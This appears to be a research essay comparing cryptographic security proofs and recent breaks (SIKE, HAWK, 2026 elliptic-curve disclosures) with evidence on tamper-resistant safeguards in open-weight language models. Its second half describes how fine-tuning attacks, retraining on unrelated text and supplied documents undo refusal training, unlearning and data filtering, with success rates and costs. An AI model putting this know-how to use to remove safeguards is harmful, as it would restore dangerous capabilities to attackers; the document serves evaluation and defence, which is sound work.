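In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, Koblitz and Menezes generalized from cases like these and argued that the name overstates what the proofs establish. Few people read long security proofs closely, so mistakes survive. Designers advertise a reduction and then choose key lengths as if it lost no security, when it may lose a great deal. And a proof covers only the attacks in its model. Koblitz and Menezes wanted users to treat reductions as one argument among several, alongside long experience with attacks, but they did not want cryptographers to stop writing reductions.

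Their most worrying example is HMQV, a faster version of a well-known key agreement method, which Hugo Krawczyk proposed a year later. It was faster partly because it left out a check on the other party's public key, which his proof had seemed to show was unnecessary. Menezes found mistakes in the proof, as well as attacks that recover a user's secret key when the check is missing. As well as giving false comfort, the flawed proof had led Krawczyk to remove a precaution that worked.

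Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of theoretical cryptography, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood the purpose of theoretical work and blamed rigorous analysis for the mistakes of people who had done it badly. On this view, a wrong proof should be replaced with a correct one. Judging schemes by intuition and failed attempts to break them would bring back the problems that definitions and proofs were invented to solve.

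OCB2 is evidence for both sides. An international body standardised a scheme whose proof was wrong, as Koblitz and Menezes would have predicted. But the proof stated the condition that the component needed, and the attack works by violating that condition. Anyone who compared the scheme with the condition could find the flaw, see that OCB2 was the only version of OCB that had it, and work out how to repair it.

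Goldreich seems right that proofs are worth having, and Koblitz and Menezes seem right about how to use them. After HMQV, a designer who has a proof should usually resist dropping other protections. A developer with a persuasive safety case will be similarly tempted to remove a filter that the case makes look redundant.

### SIKE: a false assumption

SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key, and its designers hoped it would resist quantum computers. Each computer's secret was a map from one elliptic curve to another. Each side published the second curve and where the map sent certain points, because the scheme could not work with the curve alone. The designers assumed that nobody could work out the map even with these extra points. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the points did help an attacker against some modified versions of the scheme, but SIKE itself seemed safe.

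In July 2022, NIST's *Third Round Status Report* moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation and described it as still under consideration for a standard. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that combined the extra points with a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani, a pure mathematician. Their program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about 62 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. It also solved a smaller challenge version, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in about six minutes.

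No proof could have helped, because every proof about SIKE assumed what Castryck and Decru refuted. The assumption had stood for 11 years, and they refuted it using an even older theorem. Most cryptanalysts who had failed to break SIKE had not known that the theorem was relevant. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, they shared a blind spot, and more years of the same kind of effort might not have removed it.

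The general problem of finding a route between two curves without the extra points is still unsolved. The signature scheme SQIsign relies on that problem being hard and does not publish such points for its secret route. In May 2026, NIST kept SQIsign as one of nine schemes in its competition for additional signatures.

### HAWK: a symmetry nobody had found

HAWK was another of the nine. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the choice on 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that roughly halved HAWK's strength in bits.

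The scheme uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, HAWK publishes a disguised version of a simple grid, and the secret key is the transformation that connects the two. The designers had already amended one of their assumptions after other researchers refuted it in 2024 by pointing out a symmetry of the grid, which is a way of moving its points that leaves the whole grid unchanged. The amended assumption allows for that symmetry.

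van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved what a further symmetry would do. An attacker who knew a suitable one could replace HAWK's problem with a problem of at most half the size, which would halve the number of security bits. They presented their work as support for the amended assumption, since nobody knew of such a symmetry. The Hacker News (2026) notes that they said at the time that their result did not affect HAWK.

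Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model worked on the key idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. A human team with one person on the problem might have stopped if that person had dismissed the idea.

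In their paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis (2026) use a reduction, the same tool Rabin used to prove his scheme secure. They prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that anyone who can find the shortest step between points in a grid of about half HAWK's dimension can recover a HAWK key. The work of finding a shortest step grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent.

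For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from about 2^64 operations to about 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The designers had published HAWK-256 only as a target for cryptanalysts. They proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use, and recovering a key for either would still be impractical. But the attack ended HAWK's chances, because users would need keys twice as long to restore the promised strength, and HAWK's main attraction was its compactness.

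NIST now states on its competition page that the HAWK submission team has withdrawn the scheme, although The Hacker News counted it among the nine third-round schemes in July. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers also confirmed the attack.

Whether HAWK's assumption was false depends on how it is stated. The claim that the work of recovering a key grows exponentially with the size of the grid still stands, but the claim that a key of a given size provides a given number of bits of security was wrong by a factor of about two in the exponent. Users need the numerical version to choose a key, which is why Naor and Bellare insisted on numbers.

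Green finds it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos combined known tools more thoroughly than people had. SIKE was broken in a similar way, with an old theorem that nobody had thought to apply. If many undiscovered attacks are of this kind, AI models that can work through the literature without tiring will find more of them, and a record of failed human attempts is weaker evidence of security than it was before such models existed.

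### The lattice papers of 30 November

In the second half of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI model had broken widely used cryptography, and some people claimed on social media that RSA had been broken. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an internal research version of Claude had found. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper gives new methods by which a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the encryption and signature standards that NIST chose to replace RSA and elliptic curves. The results in the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

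A newly formed panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had read the results before publication. It concluded that they give ordinary computers no new way to break widely used lattice schemes. The attack would take a quantum computer far more than 2^1000 operations even against the standards' lowest security level. The panel called it "galactic", a term for methods that are faster in theory, but only on problems far too large to run in practice. Trying every key would take far fewer operations, so the standards remain unbroken even in the strict sense, which counts any attack faster than trying every key as a break.

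ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a repeating pattern, which keeps their keys short. The panel found that the quantum method offers no advantage against encryption that uses less structured lattices. Relying on the pattern had always required an extra assumption, that it wouldn't help attackers, and cryptographers had kept less structured schemes in reserve partly for that reason. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but considers it an open question whether they could ever improve it enough to matter.

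### What the December announcements state

The following week, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US government agencies announced that AI companies had told them of separate, unpublished discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as adding that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

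NIST (2026) then said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, without naming any algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement refers to research "reported by Anthropic", which appears to mean the published lattice papers and not the private discoveries.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not the result of programming errors, so software updates cannot remove them. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses.

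Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave a separate assessment. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, though he too saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). As of 6 December, none of these bodies had publicly said which algorithms are weaker than people believed.

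### What people have inferred

Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected. The agency tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups about the size of P-256. For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures, it accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mention none.

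An attack could plausibly endanger P-256 but not P-384. The best published attack on an elliptic curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations for an n-bit curve, which gives P-256 128 bits of security and P-384 192. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method removed 40% of the bits of security from both. P-256 would have about 77 bits left, which a well-funded attacker could overcome, and P-384 would have about 115.

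The inference is weakened by how the NSA introduces its list, as examples of algorithms that its existing rules do not approve. P-256 might be on the list for that reason alone. Those rules could also explain the choice of stopgaps. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the urgency of the advice or for what Schneier heard about P-256. But Schneier's source is anonymous, and "broken" in the strict sense could mean a loss of only a few bits of security.

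Others have drawn different conclusions. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, infers from all this that P-256 probably offers much less than 128 bits of security, but has "no idea" how much less.

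On the public evidence, a serious weakness in 256-bit curves is more likely than not, though its size is unclear. There is no comparable evidence against RSA, but that is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago, because the lack of a published attack is no longer a fair guide to what the best cryptanalysts outside intelligence agencies can do. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

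The weaknesses had always existed, but two companies found them separately at around the same time, presumably because similar models had become good enough to find them. When a new tool makes an attack possible, others are likely to discover the attack soon after the first group does.

### Tracing a failure to the systems it affects

In each of these episodes, cryptographers could quickly work out which other systems were in danger, because designers had written down each scheme's assumptions.

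| What turned out weaker | Systems in doubt as a result | Related systems that rely on something else |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE's route problem with extra points (2022) | Other schemes that publish the same kind of points | SQIsign |
| HAWK's lattice problem (July 2026) | None in use | Falcon, ML-DSA |
| Structured lattices, against a quantum computer (November 2026) | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory only | Encryption with less structured lattices |
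| Undisclosed (December 2026) | Not stated; 256-bit elliptic curves by inference | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and NIST's other post-quantum standards |

HAWK is the clearest case because its assumptions were documented before the attack. In May, *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) noted that HAWK relied on different assumptions from ML-DSA and Falcon, although all three use lattices. When the attack was published in July, nobody had to guess whether it also applied to the other two. Someone who knew only that a "lattice signature" had failed might well have abandoned Falcon, a close relative of HAWK.

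In December, the companies could tell people which standards to adopt without revealing the attack, because the cryptographic assumptions were stated. They could say that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and outsiders could check this. The two companies have begun replacing their own vulnerable systems on that basis. The stated assumptions are less useful for finding out which existing systems are in danger while the weakened problem has not been publicly identified. An engineer can list every system that depends on P-256 and every system that depends on RSA, but does not know for certain which list to worry about.

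Separate assumptions can also fail together. In 1994 Peter Shor described a method by which a large quantum computer could solve both factoring and the elliptic-curve problem, even though the two look quite different and an advance on one need not help with the other. Calling two problems independent is again a judgement based on what people have so far failed to find.

The review panel advised combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this in 2019, when they tested SIKE on real web traffic together with an elliptic curve. The curve still protected that traffic when SIKE was broken. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older algorithm such as an elliptic curve. If an attack weakens the curve, ML-KEM will still protect the traffic.

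## How have safeguards built into a model's weights held up?

The public record on safeguards in a model's weights covers only a few years, compared with half a century for broken ciphers, but other teams have already retested many of the claims in it. A handful of fine-tuning steps can often undo ordinary refusal training. In 2024, two teams reported methods that seemed to last much longer.

### Two methods from 2024 and their retest

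RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal response to harmful material looks like random noise, so that an attacker who retrains it has little to build on. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other method, TAR, which simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training so that later attacks restore less of the blocked ability. TAR's second training goal keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

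The researchers measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, and guessing gets 25% of them right. An unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks. Models protected by earlier methods returned to above 60% after the same attacks.

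An average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only the one that works best. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the models that both teams had released.

| What the designers reported | What Qi and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| RepNoise: after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions | In two of three settings, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one |
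| TAR: of three attacks on biosecurity knowledge, two fail completely and one restores a score of about 45% | All three restore a score above 60% in their best runs |
| TAR, first version: the model scores about 25% before any attack, as if it had lost the knowledge | The same model scores above 45% when the questions come in a different format |
| TAR: ordinary abilities largely survive | The second version's score in school mathematics is 5%, down from 74% |

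The first two results needed almost no change to the designers' own attacks. The RepNoise code had removed all randomness, so repeating an attack always gave the same outcome. Qi and colleagues restored the randomness and ran each attack five times. The designers' figures fell within the range of these runs, so they had reported their results correctly but had seen only one of the possible outcomes. If an attack works one time in three, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who runs it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

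TAR's designers traced the problem with their first version to biology texts mistakenly included in the material the model was supposed to retain. The second version no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds than the unprotected model did (32% versus 22% on one test).

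According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers originally claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. The attacks in the retest took 1,000 steps. In their paper, the designers now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report 26 attacks.

Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and accept that such methods may make attacks harder for some attackers, but they object to broad claims of durability. They point to the ratings for safes as a better model. A "TL-15" rating, for example, means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

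### Why the designers' figures are higher

TAR and RepNoise fit a wider pattern. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that has withstood more than several hundred training steps when outsiders attacked it.

The two figures are in different units, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. One step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so "several hundred steps" and "ten thousand examples" can describe the same attack. The comparison is fairer for TAR because the claim and the retest are both measured in steps, and the safeguard failed at a fifth of the claimed number.

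Outsiders also have different incentives, because they can publish a successful attack, while a designer who finds one has to fix the method or weaken the claim, and may run out of time or ideas. TAR's designers did add attacks that had broken earlier versions of their method, which is good practice, but the final version resists mainly the attacks they had thought of.

Most developers of leading open-weight models publish no test of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

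### TamperBench: the same tests for 21 models

Each team chose its own attacks and scores, so the methods were hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Two retrain a model on harmless material, as an ordinary customer might. Six retrain it on harmful material, and one manipulates its internal signals without changing the weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which researchers had added published defences, including TAR.

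Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 variants of each kind of tampering on each model, or about 7,560 attacks in all. A separate program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. The researchers then kept the most harmful result among the attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Without this limit, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%, which would not count as reversing its safeguards.

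With the limit in place, the worst-case score still exceeded 0.74 for every model. The unprotected models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. Retraining on harmless material also made models more harmful, though less so.

TAR did best of the five defended versions, cutting the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model as released, so someone attacking the TAR model had much less competence to preserve. Part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable overall.

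Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On the two models where the comparison was clearest, four defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

These scores show that the models had stopped refusing, but not that a model with 8 billion parameters could help anyone build a weapon. A convincing answer may be wrong, and MMLU-Pro does not test dangerous skills. TamperBench is therefore strong evidence against relying on refusals, but weaker evidence about how dangerous models are without them.

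### Training for longer

TamperBench varied the attacks in many ways, but in *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) varied only how long the attacker kept going. They surveyed fifteen recent defences and tested six of them on four open-weight models at three attack strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general competence at 21 points in each run, and did the same with unprotected models for comparison.

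In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench also used. The defences made almost no difference by the end of training in the strongest attack on Llama 3.1, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected model reached 0.528.

All 72 results count as increases, but they varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA held on one of the four models, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. However, VAA had already made that model much less competent before the attack, lowering its average score on four tests from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness under VAA rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while competence dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have gained little from the final model, but might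 have done better by stopping earlier.

In other runs, the attack succeeded without making the model less competent. One defended Llama 2 model became more competent as its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393. In most runs, harmfulness started to rise during the first pass through the training material, at about the same stage as in an unprotected model, so the defences did little to delay the attack.

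Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues had found that single runs can mislead, but here that mostly means a determined attacker could do better. VAA's success on Zephyr was also shown only for the amount of training tested.

### The attacker that each defence assumes

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the fifteen defences share a weakness: each is designed to resist only a limited attacker. Some train a model to keep refusing when its weights or internal signals change by a small amount. Others scramble the signals that harmful material produces in the model at the time of training. Several, including TAR, simulate a short attack during training. The rest are meant to make the model lose general competence if it learns harmful material, leaving the attacker with a broken model. With enough training, an attacker can push the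 model beyond the conditions each defence was designed for.

The defender also has to commit first, because the attacker can study the weights once they are public and then decide how long to train. Simulating longer attacks before release helps the defender only until someone trains for longer than the simulations covered.

The designers of AES also committed first, and attackers have had decades to study the result. But strengthening a cipher takes the defender little effort, since adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the user. Rehearsing attacks that are twice as long takes about twice as much simulated training, and an attacker can cancel the gain by doubling the length of one run. TAR's protection does extend somewhat beyond its rehearsals, which lasted 64 steps, whereas most of its designers' test attacks lasted 500. But the designers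 could not calculate how far the protection would extend, so they had to test it.

Between them, Qi, Hossain, Zloczower and their colleagues tested 15 different defences, some of which are also among the 15 in the survey. No defence held on every model they tried it on, and the clearest success was VAA on Zephyr. The researchers chose which defences to test, as in the earlier studies that broke 31 of 34, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both those studies and Qi's. But TamperBench and *A Few Steps Further* come from other groups, so the high failure rate does not depend on one team's unusual skill.

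### Unlearning hides more than it removes

Many of these defences are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. If it worked, anyone retraining the model would have to teach it the subject from the beginning.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with other methods, including two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. Before any attack, both lowered the biosecurity score to about 30%. After an average attack, the scores rose to 64.9% and 61.3%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists other ways supposedly unlearned knowledge has come back, including jailbreaks, rephrased questions and retraining on unrelated tasks.

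Safeguard failures are most revealing when they follow retraining on unrelated text, because that text does not contain the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retrained a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics. The new text had nothing to do with biology, yet the protection quickly stopped working, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and instead adds a thin "wrapper" that further training can strip away.

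Therefore, when a developer says that a model has unlearned a subject, the model's weights often still contain knowledge of the subject, even though the model fails a test on it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering is meant to avoid this problem. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not. The strictest version of their filter dropped every document with at least two terms connected with biological threats, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects.

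O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Retraining the models on unrelated text did not change their scores on biological threats, as one would expect if they had never had the knowledge.

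The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attacker's share was

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The attack went through the same text twice, so the share of distinct text was only about half that. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the attack also took about 0.055% of the original computing. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an inability argument, described earlier, allowed for further training on the order of a tenth of the original computing. That would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues tried. An attacker might struggle to find that much relevant text, but the experiment covers only a small part of the range that such a safety case would need. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that 10,000 steps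 and 300 million tokens are "not a very large amount".

Their work also exposed a problem with the questions most of this research relies on. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the biosecurity part of WMDP. A score in the forties, like that of TAR's first version, may therefore reflect good guessing as well as knowledge, although the scores above 60% in the retest are harder to explain that way. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also tested the models without showing all the options together.

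The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Nobody knows whether filtering would protect a frontier model for as long.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Filtering has worked well for broad technical subjects and poorly elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective in their study of gpt-oss, and that other teams have had little success with narrow scientific topics. They can't say exactly why, because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, who are listed first on this review, also led *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not neutral judges of filtering, but they report these failures plainly.

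Filtering also does little to change how a model behaves. Models trained without toxic or generally harmful text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, but it doesn't need any particular document to be rude or to try to comply with a bad request. Filtering may also be difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

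Filtering resists retraining better than unlearning does, but the size of the advantage varies between studies. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after filtering individual tokens. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering whole documents, so the advantage of document filtering ranges from slight to large, depending on the model, the subject and the method it is compared with. With both filtering and unlearning, larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, relative to their original training, though unlearning weakened faster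 with size.

It is hard to build a good filter for removing dangerous documents from training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes one that catches 98% of them, but only 44% of what it removes is dangerous. If the training data contained a million dangerous documents, the model would still see 20,000 of them.

There is also some doubt about why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained without certain documents contains no information specific to them, but the proof does not cover how quickly the model can learn that material later. The paper also reports that expressing the unfiltered model's weights differently, without changing its answers, made it slower to attack than the filtered model, even though it still had all the dangerous knowledge. This result applies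 to particular attacks and a limited budget, and it does not show that filtering failed, but it does mean that slow recovery under one attack is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

Tests of filtering are getting stricter as well. *DETER* (2026), which proposes another way to suppress dangerous knowledge during the original training, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier tests. It therefore adjusts the attack to each model and estimates how much training a full reversal would take, by measuring how much the model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. This is more informative than reporting that a model withstood a fixed number of training steps.

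### Ignorant models can still read

The filtered model mentioned earlier came from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

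How much this matters depends on what the model adds. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who already has the right document could read it without help. The danger is greater if the model can find scattered sources, judge which are reliable and apply them to a practical problem. Human experts do this much better than novices, and a model with expert knowledge may likewise do it better than one without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, so the protection that filtering still provides is unmeasured for the kind of use that is becoming most common.

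Several ways around a safeguard, such as supplying the model with a text, require no change to the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves often have easier options.

### Does delay still deter attackers?

A defender could accept all of this and still argue that a safeguard, like a lock, only has to last long enough for most attackers to give up. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues outlined for a hosted assistant relies on the same reasoning.

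Hossain and colleagues found some evidence for this reply when they also ran a much weaker attack, with little training and mostly harmless material. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against it, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 and from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 model. Defences like this could protect customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. They are also more useful when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because the developer then decides how long the training lasts and can keep it within the range where the defence works.

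With open weights, computing costs are unlikely to stop a serious attacker. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that a 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. That is plausible, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A model a hundred times as large would need roughly a hundred times as much computing per token, or about $20,000 for the same amount of text. The post also notes that its author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Rathi and Radford have since partly answered that question for small models.

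Data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training material. Dangerous material could be harder to obtain than the WMDP data, which is a harmless substitute. But they say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it does, so the estimate is too uncertain for a safety case to depend on.

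This argument supports filtering more than it supports refusal training or unlearning. After refusal training or poor unlearning, the model still contains the knowledge, so an attacker needs little or no specialist text to restore access to it. If the model was filtered well, the attacker has to find the missing facts and check that they are right, which could be a real barrier for a novice working alone.

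Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, others can use it without removing the safeguards themselves, just as they can reuse a published jailbreak.

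## Can an AI safeguard rest on a stated hardness assumption?

The evidence for the safeguards described so far is a record of attacks that failed or took a long time. Cryptographers would also want a reduction, a proof that anyone who undoes the safeguard could solve a simply stated problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. For an open-weight model, the theorem might be that anyone who uses fewer than 2^70 operations to make the model answer 60% of a given set of dangerous questions, while keeping 90% of its general ability, can also factor a given number. Nobody has proved anything like it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls research on mathematically verifiable safety limits promising, but notes that nobody has demonstrated such limits at the scale of a leading model.

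The invented theorem contains a definition of success, an attack budget and a problem believed to be hard. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* explains what the first two would involve. It defines a certificate of resistance as a minimum number of training steps that every attack in a stated family needs to succeed. The certificate has to specify how much recovery counts as success, which training methods the attacker may use, and whether the attacker may rearrange the weights before training. If one attack in the family works in ten steps, the certified minimum can't be higher than ten, so an average over 26 attacks, like the one TAR's designers reported, would not qualify.

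### What stands in the way

"Harmful" has no mathematical definition. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, but no calculation shows whether a paragraph about how a virus spreads will help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. They therefore assume a function, φ, that judges each answer, but they don't say how to compute it.

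A researcher can use a test score instead, as the invented theorem does, but then the theorem's guarantee covers only the score. The guessable questions in WMDP showed that a score can be a poor measure of a dangerous ability.

Cryptographers once had a similar problem, since nobody could list which facts about a message were sensitive. Goldwasser and Micali avoided it by requiring that an encrypted message reveal nothing. The equivalent for a safeguard would be to block all further training, harmful or not. Such a strict requirement is a much bigger drawback for safeguards than for encryption, because many people download open weights to train them further.

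A second obstacle is that the released model contains no secret key. The attacker has the same file as an honest user, and it contains everything needed to run the model. This doesn't by itself rule out a safeguard that is hard to reverse, since SHA-256 has no secret either and nobody can find a collision. But a hash function's output doesn't show how close a guess is, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Neural networks can learn because training does provide this information. Each step measures the error and moves the weights in a direction that reduces it. A safeguard that worked like a hash function would have to remove this information for dangerous subjects and keep it for everything else.

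A developer could bring back a secret by encrypting part of the model and giving the key only to approved users. Recovering that part from the file would be as hard as breaking the cipher. But for anyone without the key, this amounts to withholding that part, and an attacker can still try to train a replacement.

That possibility puts a ceiling on every safeguard. Reversing one can never cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker can ignore the safeguarded model altogether. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, this gives

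6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 ≈ 2^74

operations, so no safeguard on them could provide more than about 74 bits of security. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the ceiling is about 86 bits. Ciphers aim for 128 or more. Nobody has ever carried out 2^128 operations, whereas the developer has already paid for the training run. The ceiling also falls as computing gets cheaper, as training methods improve, or when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards.

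A ceiling of tens of millions of dollars would still stop most attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes tamper-resistant training as aiming to bring the cost of removing a safeguard closer to the cost of full retraining. Nobody knows how close any safeguard comes. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* stopped nearly 11 bits below the ceiling.

### A theorem about slowing down training

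*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a mathematical theory of tamper resistance. Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise, one of the two methods that failed the 2024 retest. The 2026 paper separates deliberate attacks from accidents, such as a customer unintentionally weakening a model's safeguards. It excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model to imitate it).

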